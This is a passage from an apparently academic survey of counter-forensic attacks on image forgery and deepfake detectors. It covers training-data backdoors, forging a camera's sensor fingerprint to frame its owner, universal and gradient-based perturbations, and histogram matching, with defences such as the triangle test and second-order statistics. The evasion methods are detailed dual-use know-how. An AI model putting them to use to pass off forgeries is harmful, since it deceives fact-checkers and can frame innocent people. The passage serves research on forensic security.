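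Such attacks can work with little knowledge of the detector. In *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024), the attacker knows nothing about the detection model and has no access to the original training data. One version uses an uncommon facial attribute as the trigger, so the detector passes fake faces with that attribute but still catches other fakes, and an auditor looking for a strange pattern wouldn't find one. *Checkerboard* reduces the effort further by calculating its trigger from a formula instead of training a surrogate model. However, it targets general image classifiers, and forensic detectors rely on finer traces than picture content.

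All these attacks require the attacker to get images into the training data. That is plausible if the detector is trained on images from the web, but much less so if a laboratory trains it on photographs it took itself.

### Framing the owner of a camera

A forger can also target a person at test time, without altering the training data, through a fingerprint-copy attack, which fakes the sensor noise of that person's camera. Kirchner explains that two sensors are extremely unlikely to share a fingerprint, so a successful copy would be strong evidence against that person.

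Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, describe the attack as a contest between Alice, who owns the camera, and Eve, who wants to frame her. The noise W that remains after smoothing a picture I has two parts:

W = a·I·K + Θ

K is the camera's fingerprint, which is the same in every picture, and a describes how strongly it shows up. Θ is random noise that differs from picture to picture. Eve collects N of Alice's photographs, for example from a social network, and averages their noise to get an estimate K̂ of the fingerprint. She then adds it to her own picture J:

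J′ = J·(1 + α·K̂)

The factor α sets the strength of the fake fingerprint. In Goljan and colleagues' experiments, the forgery differed from the original by less than one grey level on average before the final JPEG compression (a PSNR of 51 to 53 dB). The camera identification software accepts the forgery as Alice's picture.

Eve's weakness is that averaging doesn't completely remove the random noise. If she takes a simple average over 20 photographs, K̂ still contains a twentieth of each one's random noise, and so does the forgery. A genuine picture from Alice's camera would share the fingerprint K with her other photographs, but not their random noise.

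The triangle test looks for this surplus. Alice first takes new pictures to get a clean fingerprint that Eve can't have used. Fifteen evenly lit pictures worked essentially as well as a hundred. For each old photograph I that Eve might have stolen, Alice then measures three correlations: c₁ between I and the clean fingerprint, c₂ between the forgery and the clean fingerprint, and c₃ between the noise in I and the noise in the forgery. If I and the forgery have only the fingerprint in common, c₃ should be close to

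ĉ = c₁ · c₂ · μ / q²

where μ corrects for the content of the two pictures and q is the quality of Alice's fingerprint estimate. Suppose c₁ is 0.10, c₂ is 0.12 and the correction μ/q² is 1. The prediction is 0.012. A measured value of 0.013 would be unremarkable, but 0.030 would suggest that Eve used this photograph. In practice the prediction isn't exact, so Alice calibrates the test on pictures that Eve certainly didn't use. Goljan and colleagues had 669 of these.

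Goljan and colleagues tested six forgeries under conditions chosen to favour Eve, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When Eve had averaged 20 photographs, the test identified every stolen one. With 50, it identified 60 to 100% of the stolen photographs, depending on the forgery, and with 100, it identified 20 to 76%. The worst results came from a picture with a large overexposed sky, where the sensor noise is missing. They expect the test to become unreliable for single photographs if Eve has more than about 200.

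Alice can compensate by combining evidence from many photographs. For one of the forgeries made from 100 photographs, the test detected only about 48% of the stolen pictures when Alice tested them one at a time. When she pooled 40 candidates, about half of them stolen, the detection rate rose to about 99%.

If Eve makes two forgeries with the same fake fingerprint, they share the leftover noise in K̂, so Alice can compare them with each other even if she has none of the photographs that Eve stole. At the same false-alarm rate, this comparison caught 82 to 99% of forgeries based on 20 photographs and 40 to 85% of those based on 100.

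The experiments used one camera model for Alice and one for Eve, so the exact rates may not hold for other cameras. The test also assumes that Eve relies on pictures Alice took. If Eve borrows the camera, takes her own pictures and deletes them from the memory card, Alice has no originals to compare and would need a second forgery.

Like the focused spam attack, the fingerprint copy depends on information about a particular victim. But with the fingerprint copy, the victim usually has the same information and can use it to defend herself.

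### One pattern for many images

At the other end of the scale is the universal perturbation. To compare it with an attack on one image, let C(I) be the detector's answer for image I, let t be the answer the attacker wants, and let ε be the largest change allowed at any pixel. For one image, the attacker looks for a pattern v such that

C(I + v) = t, with |vₖ| ≤ ε at every pixel k

For a universal perturbation, the attacker looks for one v such that

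C(I + v) = t for at least a share 1 − δ of all images I, with |vₖ| ≤ ε at every pixel k

If δ is 0.1, the pattern has to work on at least 90% of images.

The second task generally requires a larger change. In a simplified example, each image has only two pixels, which the attacker changes by v₁ and v₂. Image A passes as real if v₁ − v₂ is at least 2, and image B passes if v₁ + v₂ is at least 2. Either image alone needs a change of only one grey level per pixel (+1 and −1 for A, +1 and +1 for B). A pattern that works on both must meet both conditions, and adding them shows that v₁ must be at least 2, so the largest change doubles. If a third image, C, passes only when v₁ is −1 or lower, the best pattern of any size works on only two of the three images.

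A pattern that works on several images must be at least as large as the smallest change that works on the most difficult one. It is usually larger, because a change that helps with one image may do little for another. The task is easier if the attacker accepts success on a smaller share of the images, since the attacker can then give up on the most difficult ones.

In *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020), Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on four video detectors from the three winning teams of the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a public competition. Each detector finds the face in a video frame, crops it and passes it to a convolutional network, then combines the scores of several frames to label the video real or fake. The test set contained 100 real and 100 fake videos, totaling 30,300 frames.

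In the individual attack, the researchers computed a separate change for every frame. For the universal attack, they trained one pattern to make fake videos pass as real and another to make real videos look fake, using 100 videos that were not in the test set. The training minimised

Σ E[L(F(r(I + v)), t)] + c·‖v‖₂

The sum runs over the training frames. F is the detector's output, and L is a penalty that grows as the detector assigns less probability to the answer t. The function r shifts, resizes or adds noise to the frame at random, and E is the average over these variations, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact way of cropping the face. The last term penalizes large patterns, and c sets how strongly.

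Both attacks succeeded on 100% of videos against the detector the researchers had prepared them for, but the universal patterns changed pixels more. Averaged over frames, the largest pixel change in the individual attack was 0.005 to 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one to three grey levels out of 255. For the universal patterns it was 0.156, or 40 grey levels, and Neekhara and colleagues describe the result as more visible.

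The 12- to 31-fold difference between those figures overstates how much stronger a universal pattern has to be, because the 40 grey levels were a limit that the researchers set in advance, not the smallest change that would have worked. In a further experiment with patterns prepared on one of the detectors, limits below 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, still gave high success rates on several detectors, and the researchers considered the patterns fairly hard to see.

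The universal patterns also worked on detectors they were not designed for, with success rates from 20% to 94.5%.

A universal perturbation is more convenient for an attacker than an individual attack, which requires solving a new optimisation problem for every frame and so takes expertise and access to a detector. Attackers can share the finished pattern, and anyone can add it to a video. Unlike a backdoor trigger, which is just as easy to apply, a universal perturbation doesn't require the attacker to have poisoned the detector's training data.

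Sharing a pattern widely may also help defenders. Goljan and colleagues could compare two forgeries because Eve had used the same fake fingerprint twice. In principle, an analyst who collects many videos with the same universal pattern could recover the pattern by averaging their noise, much as analysts recover a camera's fingerprint. Cropping, resizing and compression would make this harder.

Neekhara and colleagues calculated their success rates using only videos that a detector had classified correctly before the attack. The detectors came from the winning entries but were not especially accurate, with an AUC of about 0.72 on the competition's test set. The results show how vulnerable the best public deepfake detectors of 2020 were, but the success rates can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

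## Attacks built for one forensic algorithm

For an attacker who knows a detector completely, fooling it is an optimisation problem. Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, describe the task as finding the image that is closest to the one under attack and gets the wrong answer. Let x be the edited image, v the change, f the detector's score and τ the threshold above which it flags an image. The attacker looks for

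the smallest ‖v‖ such that f(x + v) ≤ τ

where ‖v‖ is the size of the change by some chosen measure, such as its ordinary geometric length.

A linear detector illustrates the solution. Suppose it computes two features, a and b, and flags an image if 3a + 4b is above 5. An edited image with features (2, 1) scores 10, so the attacker has to lower the score by 5. This would take a reduction of 1.67 in a alone or 1.25 in b alone. The shortest route changes both features in proportion to their weights, which means moving at right angles to the boundary. The weight vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by 5, and a move of length 1 is enough. It takes 0.6 off a and 0.8 off b, which leaves the features at (1.4, 0.2), where the score is exactly 5 and the detector no longer flags the image.

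Real detectors use many more features, so an attack can succeed with a smaller change to each one. If 100 features each have a weight of 1 and the score is again 5 above the threshold, lowering each feature by 0.05 is enough.

### Removing one trace by hand

An attacker who knows which trace a detector measures may be able to design an attack directly instead of searching for one. In *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, Kirchner and Böhme (2008) designed versions of resizing and rotation that evade detectors of periodic correlations between neighbouring pixels.

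Ordinary resizing computes new pixels at regularly spaced positions. In the earlier example, which stretched the row 10, 20, 40 to 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, the positions were 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The attack shifts each position by a small random amount. With positions 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.35 and 1.9, the row becomes 11, 16, 19, 27, 38. The second value is now 1 above the mean of its neighbours and the fourth is 1.5 below. The pixels still depend on each other, but the pattern no longer repeats, so the detector can't add up the evidence over the whole picture.

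Random shifts make sharp edges look ragged, so the attack makes the shifts smaller near edges. It also applies them only to the fine detail of the image. It resizes the rest normally, then applies a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its surroundings and so breaks up the regular pattern. Because this filter would blur the fine detail, the attack processes the two parts separately and adds them together at the end.

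Böhme and Kirchner report results for up to 200 images, with the detector set to raise false alarms on 1% of originals. The detector easily caught ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking, but it caught only 10 to 20% of the images processed with the attack. Compared with images from the same ordinary operation, the attacked images had a PSNR of 30 to 40 dB for resizing and about 40 dB for rotation. Böhme and Kirchner suspected that the attack leaves new traces, and *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) presents a detector for both ordinary and disguised resampling.

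The resampling attack replaces the editing step, so the forger never produces an image with the usual traces. Böhme and Kirchner call this an integrated attack, as opposed to a post-processing attack, which repairs an image after editing. When a forger uses noise to hide a contrast change, an integrated attack adds the noise before the software rounds the pixel values, so the noise and rounding errors partly cancel out. A post-processing attack starts from rounded values and has to estimate where the histogram's gaps and peaks are, and it distorts the image slightly more than an integrated attack does. In one test, a histogram detector caught every ordinary contrast change at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but caught none made with the integrated attack at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

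Sometimes the attacker can directly calculate the solution that distorts the image least. When cameras fill in missing colours, they leave a pattern that follows a known rule. Of all the images that follow this rule, an attacker can compute the one closest to the edited image. This is a least-squares problem, although rounding the result to whole pixel values may make it slightly less than optimal. Böhme and Kirchner report that this attack succeeded on all 1,000 images in a test. However, the restored patterns tended to score as even more authentic than those in real photographs, probably because cameras process images further after filling in the colours. An analyst who knows the usual range of scores might find that suspicious.

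### Following the detector's score

A neural network combines so many cues that a forger can rarely identify one trace and remove it. But an attacker who has the network can calculate its gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. The linear detector's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, but a network's varies from point to point, so the attacker usually takes several steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.

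Suppose a detector flags an image if a × b is above 1. At (2, 1) the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 2), so a small change in b affects the score twice as much as the same change in a. If the score were linear, moving to (1.8, 0.6) would lower it to 1, but it is actually 1.08 there. The gradient is now (0.6, 1.8), and a second step, to about (1.79, 0.56), brings the score within 0.001 of the threshold. A slightly longer step would cross it. This path may not be the shortest, but the attacker doesn't need to know what a and b measure to find it.

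In 2017, Güera, Wang and colleagues, in *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification*, applied two gradient attacks to a network that identifies camera models. They trained it on small patches from 1,611 images taken with ten models, and it classified 97.7% of the test patches correctly. The first attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J)

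J is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the pixels. The attack changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Of the patches the network had classified correctly, it misclassified 91.4% with the smallest ε and 96.2% with the largest.

The second attack is label-targeted. It changes the pixels that most increase the score of a chosen camera while lowering the scores of the others, until the network classifies the image as coming from that camera. The error rate was above 99% for each of the ten targets. The attack often left visible marks because it pushed pixels to their darkest or brightest value and most of the images showed flat, bright scenes, such as a cloudy sky or a white screen.

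Güera and colleagues say that their method needs only the network's predictions, not its weights. This is hard to reconcile with the attacks they describe, which use derivatives of the network. An attacker without the weights would have to estimate those derivatives or take them from a substitute network, so the error rates are best read as results for an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

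Gradient attacks are harder when the detector has no single score. Splice-localisation tools try to mark any part of an image that was pasted in from another. Rozsa, Zhong and Boult tested three such tools in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization* (2020). Each tool divides an image into patches, computes features for every patch with a network, and then uses statistics to find patches that don't match the rest. An attacker can't calculate a gradient through that last step.

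Rozsa and colleagues therefore attacked the features. They averaged the features of the authentic patches and changed the image so that the features of every patch, pasted or not, moved towards that average. For example, if authentic patches have a feature value of about 1 and pasted ones about 3, the attack aims to bring them all to 1, so that the tool finds no difference. Where patches overlap, the attack combines the changes for each patch.

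The table gives the AUC for locating manipulated pixels on two collections of spliced images. The attacker had full knowledge of the tool's feature network.

| Tool | Columbia, before | Columbia, after | DSO-1, before | DSO-1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIF-SC | 0.980 | 0.812 | 0.845 | 0.691 |
| SpliceRadar | 0.877 | 0.691 | 0.912 | 0.687 |
| Noiseprint | 0.905 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.812 |

All three tools performed worse, but still did better than chance. Rozsa and colleagues limited the computing time and say that their settings may not have been optimal, so an attacker who spent more time might do better. Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to an attack that hides the real forgery and makes detectors mark unedited areas.

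### From features back to whole pixels

The linear example ended with a pair of features, (1.4, 0.2), but the attacker needs an image. Chen and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that an attack may arrive at features that no image has.

Suppose the linear detector examines rows of three pixels. Feature a is the larger of the two differences between neighbours, and b is the average of the two. The row 10, 12, 12 has differences of 2 and 0, so its features are (2, 1) and the detector flags it. The nearest features that pass the detector are (1.4, 0.2), at a distance of 1, but no row has them because the average of two differences is always at least half the larger one. The nearest passing features that a row can have are (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.12, and they belong to the row 11, 12, 12.

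Rounding causes a separate problem. If the same detector had a threshold of 8, raising the first pixel from 10 to 10.4 would be enough to pass. But an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so saving the image would turn 10.4 back into 10 and the detector would flag it again. The attacker would have to raise the pixel to 11, a larger change than the detector requires.

For detectors based on histograms or JPEG coefficients, attackers can convert the changed features back into pixels. This is much harder for SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) features, which describe how brightness differences between neighbouring pixels follow one another, because each pixel affects several features at once. In *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2017) avoided the conversion by estimating how a support vector machine's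 output responds to changes in the pixels themselves. They also modified gradient descent to keep the pixel values as whole numbers.

They tested the attack on detectors of two kinds of contrast change and of median filtering. It succeeded in all cases, with a PSNR of 50 to 70 dB. A PSNR of 70 dB corresponds to changing about one pixel in 150 by one grey level, and 50 dB to changing about two in three. So an attack can satisfy both constraints with very little distortion, at least against these detectors.

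The rounding problem is worse for neural networks because very small changes can fool them. In *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, Tondi (2018) found that rounding tended to cancel the small changes made by existing attacks, leaving the attacks ineffective. Her method searches among images with whole pixel values, and it fooled the detectors with very small distortions.

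This affects how far Güera and colleagues' results can be relied on. They changed 32-bit floating-point values, and their smallest ε was 0.001. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a change of that size is about a quarter of a grey level, and saving the patch as an ordinary 8-bit image would remove it. Rozsa and colleagues, by contrast, rounded the pixel values before saving the attacked images.

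### Five attacks on one detector

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) tested how well attacks worked against one of the best detectors of generated images at the time. Its first example is the profile picture of Andrew Walz, a US congressional candidate invented by a 17-year-old student. The detector rated the picture as 87% fake, but as 99% real after a change too small for a viewer to notice.

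Wang and colleagues had trained this detector on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (a generator trained in competition with a second network that learns to recognise its images). The detector also worked on images from ten generators not used in its training. Its AUC was 0.966 on about 94,000 images and stayed above 0.94 after JPEG compression and blurring. It was therefore robust in Böhme and Kirchner's sense, meaning reliable under ordinary processing. They call a detector secure if it also withstands deliberate attempts to hide traces.

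Carlini and Farid used 10,000 of the fake images, each 224 × 224 pixels. Four of their five attacks assumed full access to the detector, and the fifth assumed none.

**Distortion-minimising attack.** This is the problem at the start of the section. Because the condition f(x + v) ≤ τ is awkward for gradient methods, the attack minimises a combination of the two goals:

‖v‖ + c · f(x + v)

The number c sets how much a low score matters compared with a small change. In the linear example, with the change measured by its squared length, c = 0.4 gives the move of length 1, which is just long enough. With c = 0.2 the move is half as long and the detector still flags the image, while with c = 0.8 it is twice as long as necessary. The attacker therefore searches for the smallest c that gets the image past the detector.

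With the false-alarm rate at 5%, a change of length 0.02 lowered the detection rate to 50%, and one of length 0.1 lowered it to 0.1%. Length is measured over the whole image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.02 spread evenly over the image would alter each colour value by about a hundredth of a grey level. Such changes disappeared when Carlini and Farid saved the image, even without compression.

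They therefore changed the attack to alter as few pixels as possible, each by at most one grey level, so that it still works after the image is saved. Changing 2% of the pixels got 71.3% of fakes past the detector, and changing 4% got 89.7% through. Making real photographs look fake was harder. Fooling the detector on half of them required changing almost 7% of the pixels, compared with 1% for fakes.

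In a loss-maximising attack, the attacker sets a limit on the change and then lowers the score as far as possible within it. Changing 40% of the pixels by one grey level reduced the AUC to 0.27. Changing all of them reduced it to 0.0005, which means the detector's ranking of real and fake images was almost completely reversed.

**Universal patch.** Carlini and Farid trained a single noise pattern on 5,000 other images. The pattern is plainly visible but covers only about 1% of the picture. Placing it on the fake images reduced the AUC to 0.085.

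The **universal latent-space attack** changes the generator's input instead of the finished image. StyleGAN, another generative adversarial network, takes one set of numbers for high-level attributes such as pose and hair length, and another for low-level attributes such as freckles. Carlini and Farid found one set of low-level numbers that made the detector accept images with many different high-level attributes as real. The detector's AUC on StyleGAN images fell from 0.99 to 0.17. The new images were as photorealistic as the originals but were not pixel-for-pixel copies of them.

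**Transfer attack.** For their last attack, Carlini and Farid trained a simpler detector of their own and used it to compute changes of at most one grey level per pixel. These changes reduced the AUC of their own detector from 0.85 to 0.003 and that of Wang and colleagues' detector from 0.96 to 0.22.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | AUC after the attack | By algorithm | By sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
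| Distortion-minimising | The detector | Not reported | Targeted | Targeted |
| Loss-maximising | The detector | 0.27 (40% of pixels), 0.0005 (all pixels) | Targeted | Targeted |
| Universal patch | The detector and a set of fake images | 0.085 | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
| Universal latent-space | The detector and the generator | 0.17 | Targeted | Indiscriminate, for StyleGAN images |
| Transfer | A stand-in trained for the same task | 0.22 | Targeted, through a surrogate | Targeted |

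All five attacks are targeted by algorithm because Carlini and Farid aimed them at Wang and colleagues' detector. This includes the transfer attack, although they prepared it on another network. The classification by sample is less clear-cut. The distortion-minimising, loss-maximising and transfer attacks compute a separate change for each image, so they suit a forger with one picture. But with full access to the detector, each change took less than 0.1 seconds to compute, so an attacker could also process thousands of images. The latent-space attack works for any number of new StyleGAN portraits, but it cannot disguise an existing file.

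The detector was unusually fragile. A network of the same design that recognises everyday objects needs a change more than 16 times as large before its performance drops to chance. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the forensic detector, they found a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but had not confirmed, that JPEG traces in the training images were responsible. If so, the detector might have learned something about how its training images were saved as well as how they were made.

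They also attacked a second published detector, which identifies the generator that produced an image. Attributing a ProGAN image to another generator would be an error but would not help a forger, so they counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real. Changing half of the pixels by one grey level reduced the detection rate for ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

### Full-knowledge attacks on newer detectors

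The problem persists in later detectors. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images, three of them built on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's general-purpose features help a detector recognise images from unfamiliar generators. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven, most of which had performed poorly on the new image collection with their published weights. On unaltered images, the seven then had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.99.

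When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, the AUC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The three CLIP detectors scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, so their pretrained features gave almost no protection.

These figures are not directly comparable with Carlini and Farid's. Eddoubi and colleagues altered real photographs as well as generated images, pushing each towards the wrong answer, which makes it easier to reverse the detector's ranking completely. Sixteen grey levels is also a large change, and they don't claim that viewers wouldn't notice it. Rounding should have little effect on a change that large, though. They also released a set of attacked images, prepared against all seven detectors together. Saving these as ordinary PNG files changed the AUC of other detectors by at most 0.01.

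Reconstruction-based detectors, like Pandey's, test whether an autoencoder leaves an image almost unchanged. They can be attacked through the autoencoder, which is a neural network, even though many of them have no trained classifier whose score an attacker could follow. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) used the autoencoder's gradient to make generated images harder to reconstruct.

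One version of their attack moves the compressed form of the image as far as possible from its original position, and the other directly increases the difference between the image and its reconstruction. They tested both versions on three detectors with 300 generated and 100 real images, and altered only the generated ones. The AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below with changes of three or four grey levels. The second version was more effective but also more visible.

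JPEG compression and blurring did not reliably undo the attack. Light compression restored a little of the detectors' performance, but stronger compression reduced it again. An optional component of RDD was more resistant to the attack. It tests how well the generator's denoising network handles an image, and Demchenko and colleagues left it out of their main experiments. In a test with 100 images from the generator Midjourney, the component became better at detecting attacked images as the changes grew, especially with the first version of the attack. Moving an image away from what the autoencoder reconstructs well can apparently make it easier to detect in another way.

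### Full knowledge in practice

Near-total success under full knowledge means that small changes can fool the detector and that someone with its weights can find them. Eddoubi and colleagues say that attackers rarely have such access because most deployed detectors are proprietary or show users only their outputs. Their figures for full knowledge therefore describe a worst case, not the share of forgeries that currently get through.

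The worst case is realistic for some detectors. Researchers often publish their detectors' weights, which is how Carlini and Farid obtained theirs. A reconstruction-based detector depends on the generator's autoencoder, and anyone who runs an openly available generator already has it. Demchenko and colleagues note that such a detector works best with the autoencoder that made the image, which the attacker also knows. They expect attacks to be less effective if the image comes from a proprietary generator.

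Carlini and Farid argue that full-knowledge experiments can also make an attacker's task look harder than it is. Except for the patch and the latent-space attack, their attacks had to keep a particular picture almost unchanged. A real forger can also resize, crop or recompress the picture, which often lowers detection rates by more than ten percentage points. A forger may not need a particular picture either. Many different portraits would have worked for the fictional candidate, so a forger could have kept uploading new ones until the detector missed one.

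Timing also affects whether the forger or the defender has the advantage. If a social network installs a detector first, a forger needs to find only one weakness in it. A fact-checking organisation examining old images may already know the forger's technique and can choose its detector accordingly. Carlini and Farid expect defenders to have the advantage over months or years. But a post on social media gets most of its attention within hours, so a fake exposed a year later may already have had its intended effect.

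Carlini and Farid still see some value in detectors that a committed attacker can defeat, because such detectors make convincing fakes slower and harder to produce. Even a fragile detector would have made things more difficult for the 17-year-old. But if people trust the detector too much, a fake portrait that passes the check becomes more credible than an unchecked one.

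## Attacks built for a class of forensic algorithms

A targeted attack usually moves an image just past the decision boundary of one detector. An analyst who shifts that boundary, or trains a second detector on the same features, may well catch the image again. To beat a whole class of detectors, an attacker instead alters the forged image so that the features those detectors measure match those of a real photograph.

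### Why one match defeats every rule

Let h(I) be some statistic of an image I, such as its histogram, and suppose that a detector uses nothing else. Its verdict is then g(h(I)), where the rule g could be a threshold, a support vector machine or a neural network. If the attacked image J has the same statistic as a photograph R, then

h(J) = h(R), so g(h(J)) = g(h(R)) for every g

Every detector in the class therefore classifies the forgery J and the real photograph R the same way. If they all accept R, they all accept J, and the attacker doesn't need to know any g. The analyst can't fix this by moving the threshold, combining detectors from the class, or retraining them on attacked images, because any resulting rule that flags J also raises a false alarm on R.

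For example, suppose that a row of eight pixels, with possible grey levels from 0 to 3, is 0 0 0 0 2 2 2 2 after an edit. Its histogram is (4, 0, 4, 0), with the kind of gaps that a contrast change leaves. To match a real photograph with the histogram (2, 2, 2, 2), the attacker raises two of the pixels at level 0 to level 1, and two of those at level 2 to level 3. Four of the eight pixels change by one level, so the mean squared error is 4/8 = 0.5. No match has a smaller mean squared error, because levels 1 and 3 must each gain two pixels, and each of those pixels must move at least one level.

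The attacker can choose the four pixels in 36 ways, and the choice can affect detectors outside the class. Two of the possible results are 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 and 0 1 0 1 2 3 2 3. No histogram detector can distinguish them. Only three of the seven pairs of neighbours differ in the first row, while all seven differ in the second, so a detector that compares neighbouring pixels might flag only the second.

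A class can also be narrower than its name suggests. The photograph might be the row 0 2 1 3 3 1 2 0, in which each half contains every level once. In both attacked rows, the left half contains only levels 0 and 1. A detector that computes a separate histogram for each half uses only histograms, but it can still distinguish the forgery from the photograph. An attacker has to match the exact statistic that the detectors use, which could be the histogram of the whole image or of each part.

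### Matching a histogram

Barni, Fontani and Tondi (2012), in *A universal technique to hide traces of histogram-based manipulations*, turned this argument into an attack on real images. They assumed that the analyst uses only first-order statistics, which count pixel values regardless of position, and considered this true of many practical applications at the time. Under that assumption, the attack can hide the traces of any processing tool, because only the final histogram matters, not how it became abnormal.

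The attacker first searches a database of histograms from untouched images for the one most similar to the edited image's histogram. A less similar reference would require larger changes to the image. If the reference in the eight-pixel example were (0, 2, 2, 4) instead of (2, 2, 2, 2), every pixel would have to change, two of them by two levels, and the lowest possible mean squared error would rise from 0.5 to 1.75. A similar reference also helps preserve the edit. If a forger has darkened a street scene to make it look like night, matching its histogram to that of a daylight photograph would brighten it again.

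Next, the attacker works out how many pixels to move from each grey level to each other level. For the eight pixels, the plan is:

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The edited image fixes the row totals, and the column totals are the new histogram. The attacker looks for whole-number entries that bring the column totals as close as possible to the reference histogram without distorting the image too much. An 8-bit image has 256 levels, so the full table has 65,536 entries, but a limit on the change per pixel rules out most of them. If no pixel may change by more than five levels, each row has at most 11 usable entries.

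The plan specifies how many pixels to move but not which ones, so the last step is to pick them. A change of one level is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage, so the attacker prefers busy areas. All 36 solutions of the small example have the same mean squared error, but on a real image some choices would be much more visible than others.

*A Universal Attack Against Histogram-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Fontani and Tondi, 2013) describes an attack that alters a manipulated image so that its histogram matches one from a real photograph. The paper reports that the resulting histogram is "practically identical" to that of an untouched image. In tests against detectors of contrast enhancement and splicing, the attack largely preserved the look of the picture. Copying a real histogram has an advantage over fitting the image to a mathematical model of histograms, because a real histogram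 already has the right irregularities, whereas a model might be too smooth and an analyst with a better one could notice.

The argument requires more than "practically identical," though. If a small difference remains, the attack is safe only from rules that don't react to it. Using the same reference too often is also risky, because a histogram that is normal for one photograph would look very odd to an analyst who found it in fifty unrelated ones.

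Two years later, two of the attack's designers helped build a detector that gets around it. De Rosa, Fontani and colleagues (2015), in *Second-Order Statistics Analysis to Cope With Contrast Enhancement Counter-Forensics*, used the co-occurrence matrix, which counts how often each pair of grey levels appears side by side. The attacked row 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 has the same histogram as 0 1 0 1 2 3 2 3, but the pair (0, 0) occurs once in the first and never in the second. De Rosa and colleagues found their detector very effective even on attacked images, and about as good as histogram methods on unattacked ones.

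An attacker could also try to match the co-occurrence matrix, since the general argument works for any statistic, but this is harder in practice. Moving a pixel from level 0 to level 1 has the same effect on the histogram wherever the pixel is, but its effect on the co-occurrence matrix depends on its neighbours, and correcting one pair of pixels can disturb another.

### JPEG coefficients

The same approach works on files compressed more than once. The statistic is now a set of histograms of JPEG coefficients, one for each spatial frequency. In the earlier example, saving with a step of 5 and then a step of 3 left the bins for 1, 4, 6 and 9 almost empty. The attacker wants to fill these gaps so that the coefficients look as if they had been rounded only once.

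Here the attacker can estimate a reference from the image itself instead of borrowing one. Shifting the grid of 8 × 8 blocks by a few pixels and recalculating the coefficients largely removes the effect of the earlier rounding, which gives an estimate of the coefficients before compression. Rounding that estimate with the step size recorded in the file shows what a single save would have produced. The attacker then moves coefficients between bins, limiting how noticeable the changes are at each frequency. The limits are needed because changing one coefficient alters all 64 pixels in its block. In tests, this removed the traces of double and triple compression while keeping good image quality.

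Matching a histogram also matches everything an analyst could calculate from it, including the mean, variance, entropy and leading digits of the coefficients. A detector that compares coefficients in neighbouring blocks is outside the class.

### The cheapest possible match

Early counter-forensic attacks mostly followed rules of thumb, and nobody had proved that they changed the image as little as possible. *Optimal counterforensics for histogram-based forensics* (Comesana-Alfaro and Perez-Gonzalez, 2013) derived the best way to alter an image to evade a histogram detector. It used transportation theory, the mathematics of moving material between places at the lowest total cost, with pixels as the material and grey levels as the places.

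The analysis assumes that the cost of a change is convex, so one large move costs at least as much as several small ones that add up to it. Squared error has this property, since one move of two levels costs 4 and two moves of one level cost 2 in total. With such costs, the lowest-cost plan keeps the pixels in order of brightness. Suppose two pixels at levels 0 and 2 must end up at levels 1 and 3. Under squared error, keeping their order costs 1 + 1 = 2, while moving 0 to 3 and 2 to 1 costs 9 + 1 = 10.

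The attacker can therefore sort the n pixel values of the edited image and those of the reference, then match the darkest with the darkest and so on. If x₍ₖ₎ and r₍ₖ₎ are the k-th values in the two sorted lists, the lowest possible mean squared error is

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (x₍ₖ₎ − r₍ₖ₎)²

For the eight pixels, the lists are 0 0 0 0 2 2 2 2 and 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3, and the result is again 0.5. The rule also implies that, if both images have the same number of pixels, the attacked image consists of the reference photograph's pixel values, rearranged to look like the forgery.

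Comesana-Alfaro and Perez-Gonzalez gave special attention to squared error and used their method to fool a well-known detector of double JPEG compression. An attacker who knows the detector can save further effort by looking only for the nearest histogram it accepts, which again makes the attack specific to one algorithm. Finding that histogram is harder if the accepted histograms don't form one connected, convex region. For example, a detector might accept an image with at most one pixel at some level, or with at least four. An image with three such pixels needs one more or two fewer, so an attacker who starts by removing pixels will change two instead of one.

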